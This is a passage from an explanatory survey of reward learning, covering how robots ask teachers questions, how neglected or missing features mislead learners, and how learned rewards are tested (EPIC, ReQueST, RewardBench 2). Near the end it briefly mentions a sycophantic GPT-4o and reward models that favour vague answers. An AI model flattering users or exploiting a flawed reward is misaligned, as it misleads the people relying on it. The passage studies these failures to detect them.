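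Suppose, for example, that the distance to the laptop has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres when people attend to it and 5 when they don't, and that ten demonstrations have a standard deviation of 4. If the variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which Merker and colleagues found to be roughly true, a standard deviation of 4 is about 970 times as likely when people neglect the distance as when they attend to it.

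In simulation, the demonstrators gave ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and then up to five more. The method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random, and it performed nearly as well as a version that was given the neglected features in advance. It also worked with four irrelevant objects on the table. But the simulated demonstrators ignored everything they weren't asked about, which is nearly what the weighting in step 6 assumes, so the simulation couldn't test whether that assumption holds for people.

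### What happened with 12 people

The user study with the real arm and the mug tested this. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The learner combined these with a fixed initial set, and the researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories it then ranked highest. They scaled the reward so that the best and worst trajectories in the test set differ by 1.

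| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Carried out the task as it currently would | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature had a statistically significant advantage, though it was only about 4 per cent of the scale. Unguided demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, even though the researchers had told participants all four aims of the task and repeated them before each condition.

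The main comparison varies two things at once, because the learner used the separate weighting only when the robot had named a feature. Without that weighting, the demonstrations from that condition changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. With the weighting in all three conditions, naming the feature still gave the best result, but the differences weren't significant. So the gain seems to come more from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations than from better demonstrations.

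Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only when the robot has directed people's attention, since otherwise it can't know what they were attending to. This is a fair defence of the whole system, but it doesn't show that people teach better when a robot names a feature. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the variance method on people's demonstrations.

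Participants who watched the robot's current behaviour, instead of being told which feature it had got wrong, often misidentified that feature. Five of the 12 participants still preferred watching, the same number as preferred hearing the feature named. Some explained that it was easier to correct a path they could see. The conditions didn't differ significantly in how demanding participants found them.

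### A feature that never varied

Merker and colleagues list constant features as one cause of underspecification, but their test treats low variation in a feature as a sign that the teacher was attending to it. With the laptop figures above, a standard deviation close to zero favours attention over neglect by about 3,800 to 1. In the wing where every route crosses ten units of carpet, the robot could therefore conclude that the teacher was carefully controlling how much carpet the route crossed, and ask her about something else.

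The false conclusion arises when the reference distributions come from simulated demonstrators who have a wider choice of routes than the teacher had. If the researchers simulate their demonstrators in the same wing, the carpet doesn't vary there either, whether or not a demonstrator cares about it, and the test doesn't support either explanation over the other. A more direct check would be whether the routes open to the teacher differed in carpet at all, regardless of which she chose.

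Correlated features cause a similar problem. In the old building, a teacher who keeps her trips short also crosses less carpet, so both features vary less than they would if she ignored them. The test may then indicate that she attended to both, even if she attended only to trip length. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the features' variances are independent given which features the teacher attended to, and that real features are often correlated.

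Step 3 might help the robot here. If the language model classified carpet as irrelevant to deliveries, the robot would ignore carpet, which is right for this teacher but wrong for the colleague who dislikes carpet as much as delay. The method is likely to miss unusual preferences because the prompt is about what a typical person would consider necessary.

### Asking for comparisons instead

Asking for more demonstrations returns the work to someone who has already struggled to show the neglected feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore proposed that the robot generate pairs of trajectories and ask which is better. The method keeps the earlier diagnosis and uses it to correct the learner's beliefs before the first question. The result is called an informed prior:

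| Diagnosis of the feature | Most likely weight | Uncertainty about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As the demonstrations left it |
| Underspecified | Zero | As wide as the limit on the weights allows |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Narrow |

In the second row, the limit is that the squared weights sum to at most 1. The third row uses ten votes per feature from a language model on whether that feature is irrelevant, and the prior is narrower when the votes agree.

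The robot then chooses questions by mutual information, as before. Because most of its uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, it tends to pick pairs that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing them.

In simulation, a robot arm carried either a cup past a laptop and a person, or a pointed utensil past a stove and a person. The demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the normalised reward was 13.0 per cent higher with the informed prior than with standard querying after 5 questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after 10. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

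The informed prior approximates the learner's beliefs with a bell-shaped distribution. A version of the method that used only this approximation did worse than standard querying, while one that corrected only the irrelevant features did better, though not as well as the full method. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from discarding what the learner had wrongly inferred from the demonstrations about the neglected features.

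When the method mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it discarded good information, so the robot started with a worse reward and had to relearn the feature's weight from the teacher's answers. The opposite mistake, treating a feature that never varied as well taught, may do less harm, because the prior would keep whatever uncertainty the demonstrations had left and the robot could still ask about the feature. But the robot couldn't learn about that feature if it told the teacher to focus on something else, because it then assumes that her answers depend only on the features it named.

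### When focusing on one feature backfires

Telling people what to focus on helped at first in the simulations, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the learned reward peaked after a few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues trace this to the limit on the weights. Suppose there are four features with true weights of 0.5, whose squares add up to the limit of 1. If a run of answers about the laptop pushes its weight to 0.9, the other three, if equal, can be no larger than about 0.25 each. The robot then treats the laptop as more than three times as important as keeping the cup upright, and answers about the laptop alone can't correct that. The natural remedy is to widen the person's attention as the robot learns, but the researchers leave this to future work.

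The user study was limited to ten questions for each task. Twelve people compared simulated trajectories of the coffee-carrying arm, with and without the informed prior, and with and without being told which feature to focus on. The prior and the named feature each significantly improved the learned reward. Either one alone helped about equally, and using both helped more. Being told what to focus on also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants' rankings of the four conditions didn't differ significantly, and one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

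This is better evidence than the earlier study gives because the researchers tested the two changes separately. But it only covers a robot that has the correct list of neglected features, which the researchers supplied. A program also generated the initial demonstrations. The researchers told participants which preferences to teach the robot, so the study measured how well people could convey assigned preferences.

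Comparisons seem to be less tiring than demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 among people who guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, but that difference wasn't significant.

The researchers showed the options in simulation because some would be unsafe on a real arm. Removing the unsafe ones would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare, and Tian and colleagues warn against this shortage of bad examples. The choice of trajectories also affects what else the robot can learn. In a kitchen example with a knife, a stove and a cat, few of the robot's trajectories stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, so it had few comparisons from which to learn how to balance the two. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, standard querying still brought the knife closer to the cat after ten questions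 than the informed prior did.

### Asking about reward functions

A learner can also ask a designer to choose between reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for a program that buys her flights. She prefers cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalising only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one, and on its next purchase it does.

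Her final reward shows that the $7 flight was the best on offer. The original version of inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, can infer little else from it. To learn about overnight flights, the program has to ask about options she wouldn't normally consider. It offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but by choosing the second function, she shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

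Several small questions can reveal more than a single large one. A designer who picks the best of five reward functions gives one of 5 possible answers, but comparing the five in pairs can reveal their complete order, which has 120 possibilities. Mindermann and colleagues choose the questions by mutual information. In another version, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the program fixes the rest at values that make the answer as informative as possible.

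They tested the method on choosing flights and on finding a path through a grid, each with 20 features. After as few as five answers, small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than original inverse reward design did. Questions chosen by mutual information did better still. But a program gave all the answers, using the same choice model and β that the learner assumed. Real designers might find it much harder to compare two reward functions.

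In another of their results, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the learner considered only weighted sums of features. Its uncertainty became low, yet it still behaved poorly in new environments. This can happen because mutual information measures progress in narrowing down the rewards the learner is considering, which may not include the true one.

The method also can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If none of Alice's training flights had been overnight, no choice between reward functions could have revealed that she dislikes overnight flights. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questions to new environments. The system groups the environments it encounters in use into batches, picks the question that should be most informative across a batch, and has the person answer it separately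 for each environment. Liampas reports that the system adapted quickly to new features in a simulated grid, though they had to be features it could record.

### When the recordings already exist

Sometimes the learner can't generate new behaviour and must choose its questions from a fixed set of recordings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study spurious preferences in this setting in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success, so the learner may reward still water anywhere.

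Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list of recordings. It uses mutual information to pick the recording whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward, then asks the teacher to compare that recording with a few others to find its place. The order implies a comparison between every pair, so a list of 30 recordings with no ties gives 435 comparisons from far fewer answers. But one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low in their experiments and note that the method may be sensitive to it.

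IMPEC was compared with randomly chosen comparisons, standard mutual information and volume removal, with the same number of answers for each method. In the version of the water task where the agent also has to cross a strip of lava, the average true rewards were 17.7 for IMPEC, 13.3 for mutual information, 9.8 for volume removal and 8.7 for random comparisons. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only five runs for each method and task. IMPEC's advantage over random comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 in just one task. Standard mutual information wasn't clearly better than random comparisons in any task.

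In a separate test with 25 runs, training failed twice with IMPEC and six times each with random comparisons and standard mutual information. IMPEC failed four times without active selection and three times without the comparisons implied by the list, so neither part clearly accounts for the difference. On the lava task, the random method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300 answers.

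In these results, asking questions helped less than it did in the carpet calculation, where a single well-chosen question was very useful. There the robot had two weights and knew exactly what each answer would imply about them. A neural network has thousands of weights, the learner can only estimate how much an answer will reveal about them, and it may not have a recording in which the water is still somewhere other than the goal. Fifty rounds of new preferences also failed to fix Tien and colleagues' learned rewards, which suggests that asking more questions isn't enough by itself.

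### Features missing from the learner's list

Every method so far assumes that the learner's features include whatever matters to the teacher. If the delivery robot doesn't record whether a floor is wet, it has no weight for wetness to be uncertain about, so it calculates no benefit from asking about wet floors.

The robot can still notice when it can't explain the teacher's behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the learner infer β along with the weights. The inferred β is high when some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well. If β is low for every set of weights, the person seems to be acting at random under every reward the learner can represent, which may mean that the learner lacks a feature.

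Suppose the delivery teacher's choices have always fitted β = 1. Then, on each of ten evenings in one week, she chooses between two routes with equal carpet, one of them 2 minutes quicker. She takes the quicker route on five evenings and the slower one on the other five, when the quicker corridor is wet. If time is all that matters, her choices are about 77 times as likely with a β of 0 as with a β of 1. The robot can't tell that wet floors are the cause, but it has reason to suspect that something has changed.

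Bobu and Peng's *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* lists three options for what the robot should do next: ignore the person's input, learn from it only in proportion to the robot's confidence, or stop and ask for help. Ignoring the input keeps the robot from learning a spurious preference, but the robot could learn about the floors only by asking for help.

A low β can have other causes, such as a tired teacher. More seriously, a missing feature may not lower β at all. Suppose the dry corridor also has 3 units less carpet. The robot can then explain the teacher's detours as a dislike of carpet, and it has no reason to suspect anything else. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion. It is more likely when the learner can represent many different rewards, because one of them will probably fit. Bobu and colleagues see no solution except much more varied input, so that eventually no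 single wrong reward explains all of it.

If the robot does discover that a feature is missing, the teacher can try to add it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses feature traces, in which the teacher guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For wet floors, the teacher might push the robot from the middle of a puddle to dry carpet. The method assumes that the feature falls steadily along the way, so any two points on a trace form a labelled comparison. It also treats all starting points as equal to each other, and likewise all end points. Ten traces of 21 points each produce 2,190 comparisons, which are used to train a small neural network to score the new feature between 0 and 1. The robot can then learn a weight for the feature as it would for any other.

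For some features, no path leads steadily down from the highest value to the lowest. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) therefore lets the person say that a trace starts or ends at a value in between. According to Bobu and Peng, feature traces have produced rewards that generalise better, with far less human effort.

A trace works only if the robot's sensors register the difference, so a robot that can't detect water won't learn about puddles however often someone pushes it out of one. The teacher must also know what to teach. If she has never thought about wet floors, she won't offer a trace, and her behaviour won't be hard for the robot to explain until she has avoided a few of them.

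## Testing a learned reward in situations the teacher never showed

Engineers usually test a learned reward by setting aside some of the teacher's examples and checking how well the reward predicts them. Suppose the delivery robot's engineer sets aside 1,000 trips from the old building. With a weight of 0.5 on minutes and 0.5 on carpet, the robot always predicts that the teacher will take the shorter route, and it is right on 88 per cent of trips. The true weights would do just as well. In the new building, the same robot predicts that the teacher will take the bare corridor, and it is right on 12 per cent of trips.

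If trips from the new building made up 1 per cent of the test, the robot's accuracy would fall only from 88.1 to 87.3 per cent. On a test of 1,000 trips, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 1 point. To detect the problem, the engineer would have to identify the ten unusual trips and score them separately. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards scored above 90 per cent on the same kind of test, but still produced policies that often failed.

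Other tests evaluate the learned reward in situations that the teacher's examples don't contain. They range from changing a single number, which takes seconds, to searching a simulator for scenes where the reward might fail.

### Changing one feature

The engineer can take a route the robot has already scored, add one unit of carpet and score it again. The learned cost rises by 0.5, although the teacher wouldn't care about the extra carpet. Researchers test chatbot reward models the same way, by rewriting an answer to change only its length or tone.

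The errors in Tien and colleagues' Feeding and Reacher tasks did damage only once the spoon had passed the mouth or the arm was spinning very fast, so small changes to features at ordinary values would hardly have revealed them. It therefore makes sense to push each feature as far as a policy could push it, in both directions. With 20 features that means 40 checks, but these might miss errors that appear only when two features change together, and there are 190 possible pairs. Testers also can't check a feature that nobody has thought of.

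### Comparing weights, and comparing behaviour

In a simulation, researchers know the true weights, so they can measure how close the learned weights are to them. A common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Another is relative reward, the true reward the learned behaviour earns divided by the maximum possible. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that both can mislead.

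Alignment doesn't measure how the weights affect the robot's choices. A carpet weight of 0.01 has an alignment of 0.99995 with the delivery teacher's true weights, but a robot with that weight would still waste nearly 100 minutes to avoid 10,000 units of carpet. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot can lose. They also prove that even if a robot earns nearly all the available reward in the situation where researchers test it, there will be other situations in which it earns almost none.

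These are worst cases, so they also measured how the quantities relate in three robot tasks. They drew 100 sets of weights at random and treated each as an estimate of a simulated user's weights. The table shows the average correlation over 1,000 combinations of user and situation, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Task | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in one situation and in another |
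|---|---|---|
| Steering a mobile robot | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

The drinks task was the only one in which good behaviour in one situation fairly reliably predicted good behaviour in another, and even there it did not for every user. But this experiment involved no learning. A real learner's errors are not random, so the correlations might be higher or lower for the weights it produces.

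### The EPIC distance

Comparing weights doesn't help when the reward function is a neural network, because its thousands of weights have no individual meaning. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the scores two rewards give and doesn't require training a policy. The distance should be zero for two rewards that always lead to the same best behaviour, even if their scores differ. The calculation has three steps.

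First, the tester chooses which situations count by setting a distribution over states, one over actions, and one over transitions. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.

Second, the tester removes any potential shaping, the points a robot gains on entering a place and loses on leaving it. Each reward R is replaced by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

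where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from the chosen distributions. If someone adds a potential Φ to the reward, the first term changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The averages change by exactly the opposite amount, so C stays the same.

Third, the tester calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

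This is 0 when the rewards rise and fall together, 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Because it uses a correlation, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the result.

The third step alone is enough to show how much depends on the first. Compare the delivery teacher's true reward, −m, with the learned one, −0.5m − 0.5c, and suppose minutes and carpet vary by equal amounts:

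| Correlation between minutes and carpet in the chosen situations | Distance between the true and learned rewards |
|---|---|
| 1 (the old building) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

The rewards are the same in every row. A tester who samples from the old building will conclude that the robot has learned the teacher's reward perfectly.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward they built to fool their own method. A simulated agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The Mirage reward matches the true one everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured distances on transitions from a policy that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

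| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by an adversarial method | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On the expert's transitions, Mirage looks about 2,000 times closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons does, yet policies trained on Mirage did far worse. It looks close because the expert almost never goes near the false goal. The mixture gets around the wall and then strays, so it visits the false goal, and the distance measured on its transitions is large. For the two learned rewards, the distance varied by less than a factor of two and correctly predicted which would train a good policy.

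A theorem connects the distance to regret:

regret ≤ 16 · K · (size of the true reward) · distance / (1 − γ)

K is how many times more common a transition can be under the best policy for either reward than in the tester's sample. It serves the same purpose as the coverage factor for the robot on the loading ramp. The guarantee is loose even with perfect coverage. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the most any policy can lose is 200, and the bound reaches that maximum at a distance of only 0.125.

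*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a regret that is small compared with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. This can happen when outcomes are random. Suppose one reward gives 1 for trying a door and another gives −1, and both add 100 if the door is open and subtract 100 if it is closed. If open and closed are equally likely, the best policy under the first reward is to always try the door, and under the second it is to never try it. But if half the sampled steps are attempts and the other steps score 0, the shared swings of 100 dominate the correlation, and the third step of EPIC gives a distance of only 0.007. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because it scales with the size of the reward, which the swings make large.

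*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a more practical objection. The second step averages over randomly paired states, so it includes moves that can't happen, such as jumping from one end of a building to the other. A network has never seen such moves in training, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

EPIC also needs a true reward to compare with. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, but ten learners that watched the teacher in the old building and started with the same prior would all agree on 0.5 and 0.5.

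### Optimising the reward and watching

A more demanding test is to train a policy on the reward and look at what it does. This exposes the spinning arm and the misplaced spoon at once, but a correct reward can look bad if training fails, and a wrong one can look good if training succeeds. Gleave and colleagues give the case of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot chooses A whenever it is available, so nobody will notice the error until A is out of reach and the robot chooses C, the worst outcome.

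A tester should also train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward, preferably in several environments with different layouts or dynamics. In the maze, the adversarial method trained a policy alongside the reward, and that policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, with a return of −5.4. A new policy trained on the finished reward got −27.3. The learned reward was apparently adequate for the places the first policy visited, but the second policy went elsewhere.

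### Searching for the failures

If several rewards fit the teacher's examples, a program can search for a situation in which they lead to different actions, rather than wait for one to turn up, and ask a person which action is right. The search uses the same information-gain calculation as active queries, but it covers whole situations, including ones that have never occurred.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world works, from random exploration in their experiments. It then uses the model to construct short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. A small group of neural networks learns the reward from the labels, and the cycle repeats. Each round contains four kinds of sequence:

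- behaviour on which the networks disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch anything the reward overrates
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the corner farthest from the trap during training and in the nearest corner during the test. Two comparison methods, which could use labels only for behaviour that occurred in training, never learned about the trap, and their agents fell into it in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without its agent visiting any, and the agent never fell in. Early on, ReQueST's learned reward kept rising past the goal, because the examples showed the agent moving up and to the right towards it. The highest-reward sequences therefore went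 to the corner beyond the goal, and the error disappeared after the user labelled them neutral.

The researchers designed this task so that the comparison methods would struggle, and they gave ReQueST the correct model of movement. When the test matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Unrealistic sequences can reveal more, and they helped in the trap task, but in a car-racing game with images they became hard to interpret, and sticking to physically possible driving worked better.

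All the users in those experiments were simulated. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional task of collecting objects. Training the world model took 160 person-hours of safe exploration, and training the reward took 10 person-hours of feedback. The agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The method relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad on sight. Reddy and colleagues doubt that people can do this for long-running decisions such as managing a transit system. A world model learned from safe exploration may also be poor at depicting dangers that the explorers never came near.

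In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) search for environments instead of behaviour. A designer writes a reward that works in a few scenes, and the program treats it as uncertain evidence of what the designer wants. The program then picks the new scene expected to give the most information about the true reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there too.

One test used a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the chosen scenes improved the reward faster than random scenes or the most crowded ones. The crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties the designer had already dealt with. One revealing scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the learned reward led to a crash.

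Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards with each method. Rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations of seven preset rules, including rules against collisions and leaving the road. In some of the proposed scenes, the car broke none of the seven rules but the experts still rated its behaviour as very poor, for example when it narrowly missed another car. A search for rule violations would not have found those scenes. The method assumes that the designer recognises bad driving and can repair the reward, and that the program's stock of scenes includes everything the car will meet. Here the scenes differed only in where the cars and cones started, so the program could not have proposed one with an icy road.

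In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) aim to check whether a robot would behave as the tester wants without working out its whole reward. They use a short set of questions that any robot can be given. In the simplest case, the tester knows the weights of her own reward, the robot uses the same features, and it always acts optimally for its own reward. The questions then come from the same kind of inequalities that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm uses, with the redundant ones removed.

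In the delivery building with four kinds of choice, it would be enough to test the robot on the two kinds that the teaching algorithm kept. The robot with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 passes when the quicker route has less carpet and fails when it has more. Passing the whole test would apply only to that building.

Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to check a robot across every environment with the same states and reward, provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

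Most people can't write down how much weight they give each feature, so the researchers also built tests from people's answers to comparisons. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, a program collected 100 answers and reduced them to six questions, which correctly sorted every robot into acceptable or unacceptable. In a pilot with real people's answers, the accuracy was 72 per cent. Real people are less consistent than the simulated one, and their preferences may depend on things outside the feature list, but the pilot was too small to show which of these explains the lower accuracy.

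### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Testing may not find every gap before the robot starts work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot work out for itself where its reward is unreliable and be careful there.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land with only dirt and grass. Later the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives in. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour where she tested it, so her choice gives no information about lava. The method expresses this as

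P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by the resulting behaviour in the test setting)

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards. It is narrow for dirt and grass, and as wide as the prior for lava.

Planning with the average of the posterior would waste this information. Suppose each step costs 1, and a lava square could be worth −5, 0 or +5:

| Route | Steps | Lava squares | Average reward | Worst plausible reward |
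|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 8 | 2 | −8 | −18 |
| Around | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the worst case goes around.

In simulated landscapes where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, robots that planned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The advantage was less clear when the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. In another version, two sensors always gave matching readings during design but later gave conflicting readings for lava, much as minutes and carpet had matched in the old building. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

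A cautious robot doesn't always pick the safer option, because the worst case depends on what it compares each outcome with. Suppose two rewards fit the old building, one penalising only time and the other only carpet. In the new building, the carpeted corridor gets a penalty of 4 under the first reward and 3 under the second, while the bare corridor gets 6 and 0. The largest penalty is 4 for carpet and 6 for bare floor, so the robot correctly takes the carpeted corridor. If it instead measures how much worse each corridor is than the better one under the same reward, the carpeted corridor is at most 3 worse and the bare one at most 2, so it takes the bare one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the need for a reference point and tried three. Comparing with typical behaviour in the design setting worked best, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

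The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. It would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as it would lava, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The problem grows with the number of unfamiliar features. If a new building has 20 features the robot has never seen, and each appears independently on 5 per cent of routes, then 64 per cent of routes contain at least one. Liampas's system also offers a milder rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward, so a large enough expected gain can justify some risk. The system also asks about new features, which reduces the need for caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to be essential.

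### Benchmarks for chatbot reward models

Developers of chatbots mostly compare reward models on public benchmarks, which are held-out tests written by others, and rarely compute distances or plan for worst cases. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, is one of the more demanding benchmarks, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Most of its questions give the reward model one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. It covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions, among other skills, and uses new prompts from people rather than ones from existing tests.

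The benchmark's scores predicted fairly well how much a reward model would help when it only had to pick the best of several answers from a chatbot. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Training a chatbot with a high-scoring reward model could still go badly, particularly if the two had started from different base models. This fits the pattern in robotics. Picking among existing answers is close to what the benchmark measures, whereas training produces answers that weren't in the benchmark and that the raters never saw.

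A reward model's test score can also stay stable when the answers it favours change greatly, as happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring vague answers. Newer tests, such as those by Fein and colleagues in 2026, therefore measure particular biases directly. But these tests still use fixed sets of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that such sets can't settle whether a repair has worked. To find out, developers also have to train the chatbot and measure traits other than the one they repaired.

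### When the tester has the same blind spots

All these tests end with a person judging the result, and that person may miss what the teacher missed. This is less serious when the teacher only failed to foresee a situation, because a search can reveal it. The delivery teacher never thought of wet floors, but she would probably object at once if a program showed her the robot rolling through a puddle. A search helps much less when a rater can't tell that a confident answer about tax law is wrong, because seeing more such answers doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

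More testers help only if they miss different things. OpenAI's expert testers, for instance, sensed a problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o that its prepared tests had missed. Suppose each tester overlooks 30 per cent of faults. If they miss faults independently, two testers together overlook 9 per cent. But if nobody with their training would notice 20 per cent of faults, two testers overlook about 21 per cent, and a hundred would still overlook 20 per cent. The experts in He and Dragan's study all came from the researchers' own institution, so they may well have shared ideas about which driving faults matter. For the delivery robot, a cleaner who works evenings would be a better second tester than another engineer.

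Automated search can test situations that a person might skip out of boredom or because they seem easy, such as an empty road. But it can vary only what its simulator contains, and the person who built the simulator has blind spots too. Logs of real incidents, near misses and complaints could supply conditions that the builder left out, but only after someone had encountered them. The perfect scores for ReQueST in the trap task and for the six-question driving test came from simulated people who knew the true reward, so they measure how well the search works when the tester has no blind spots.
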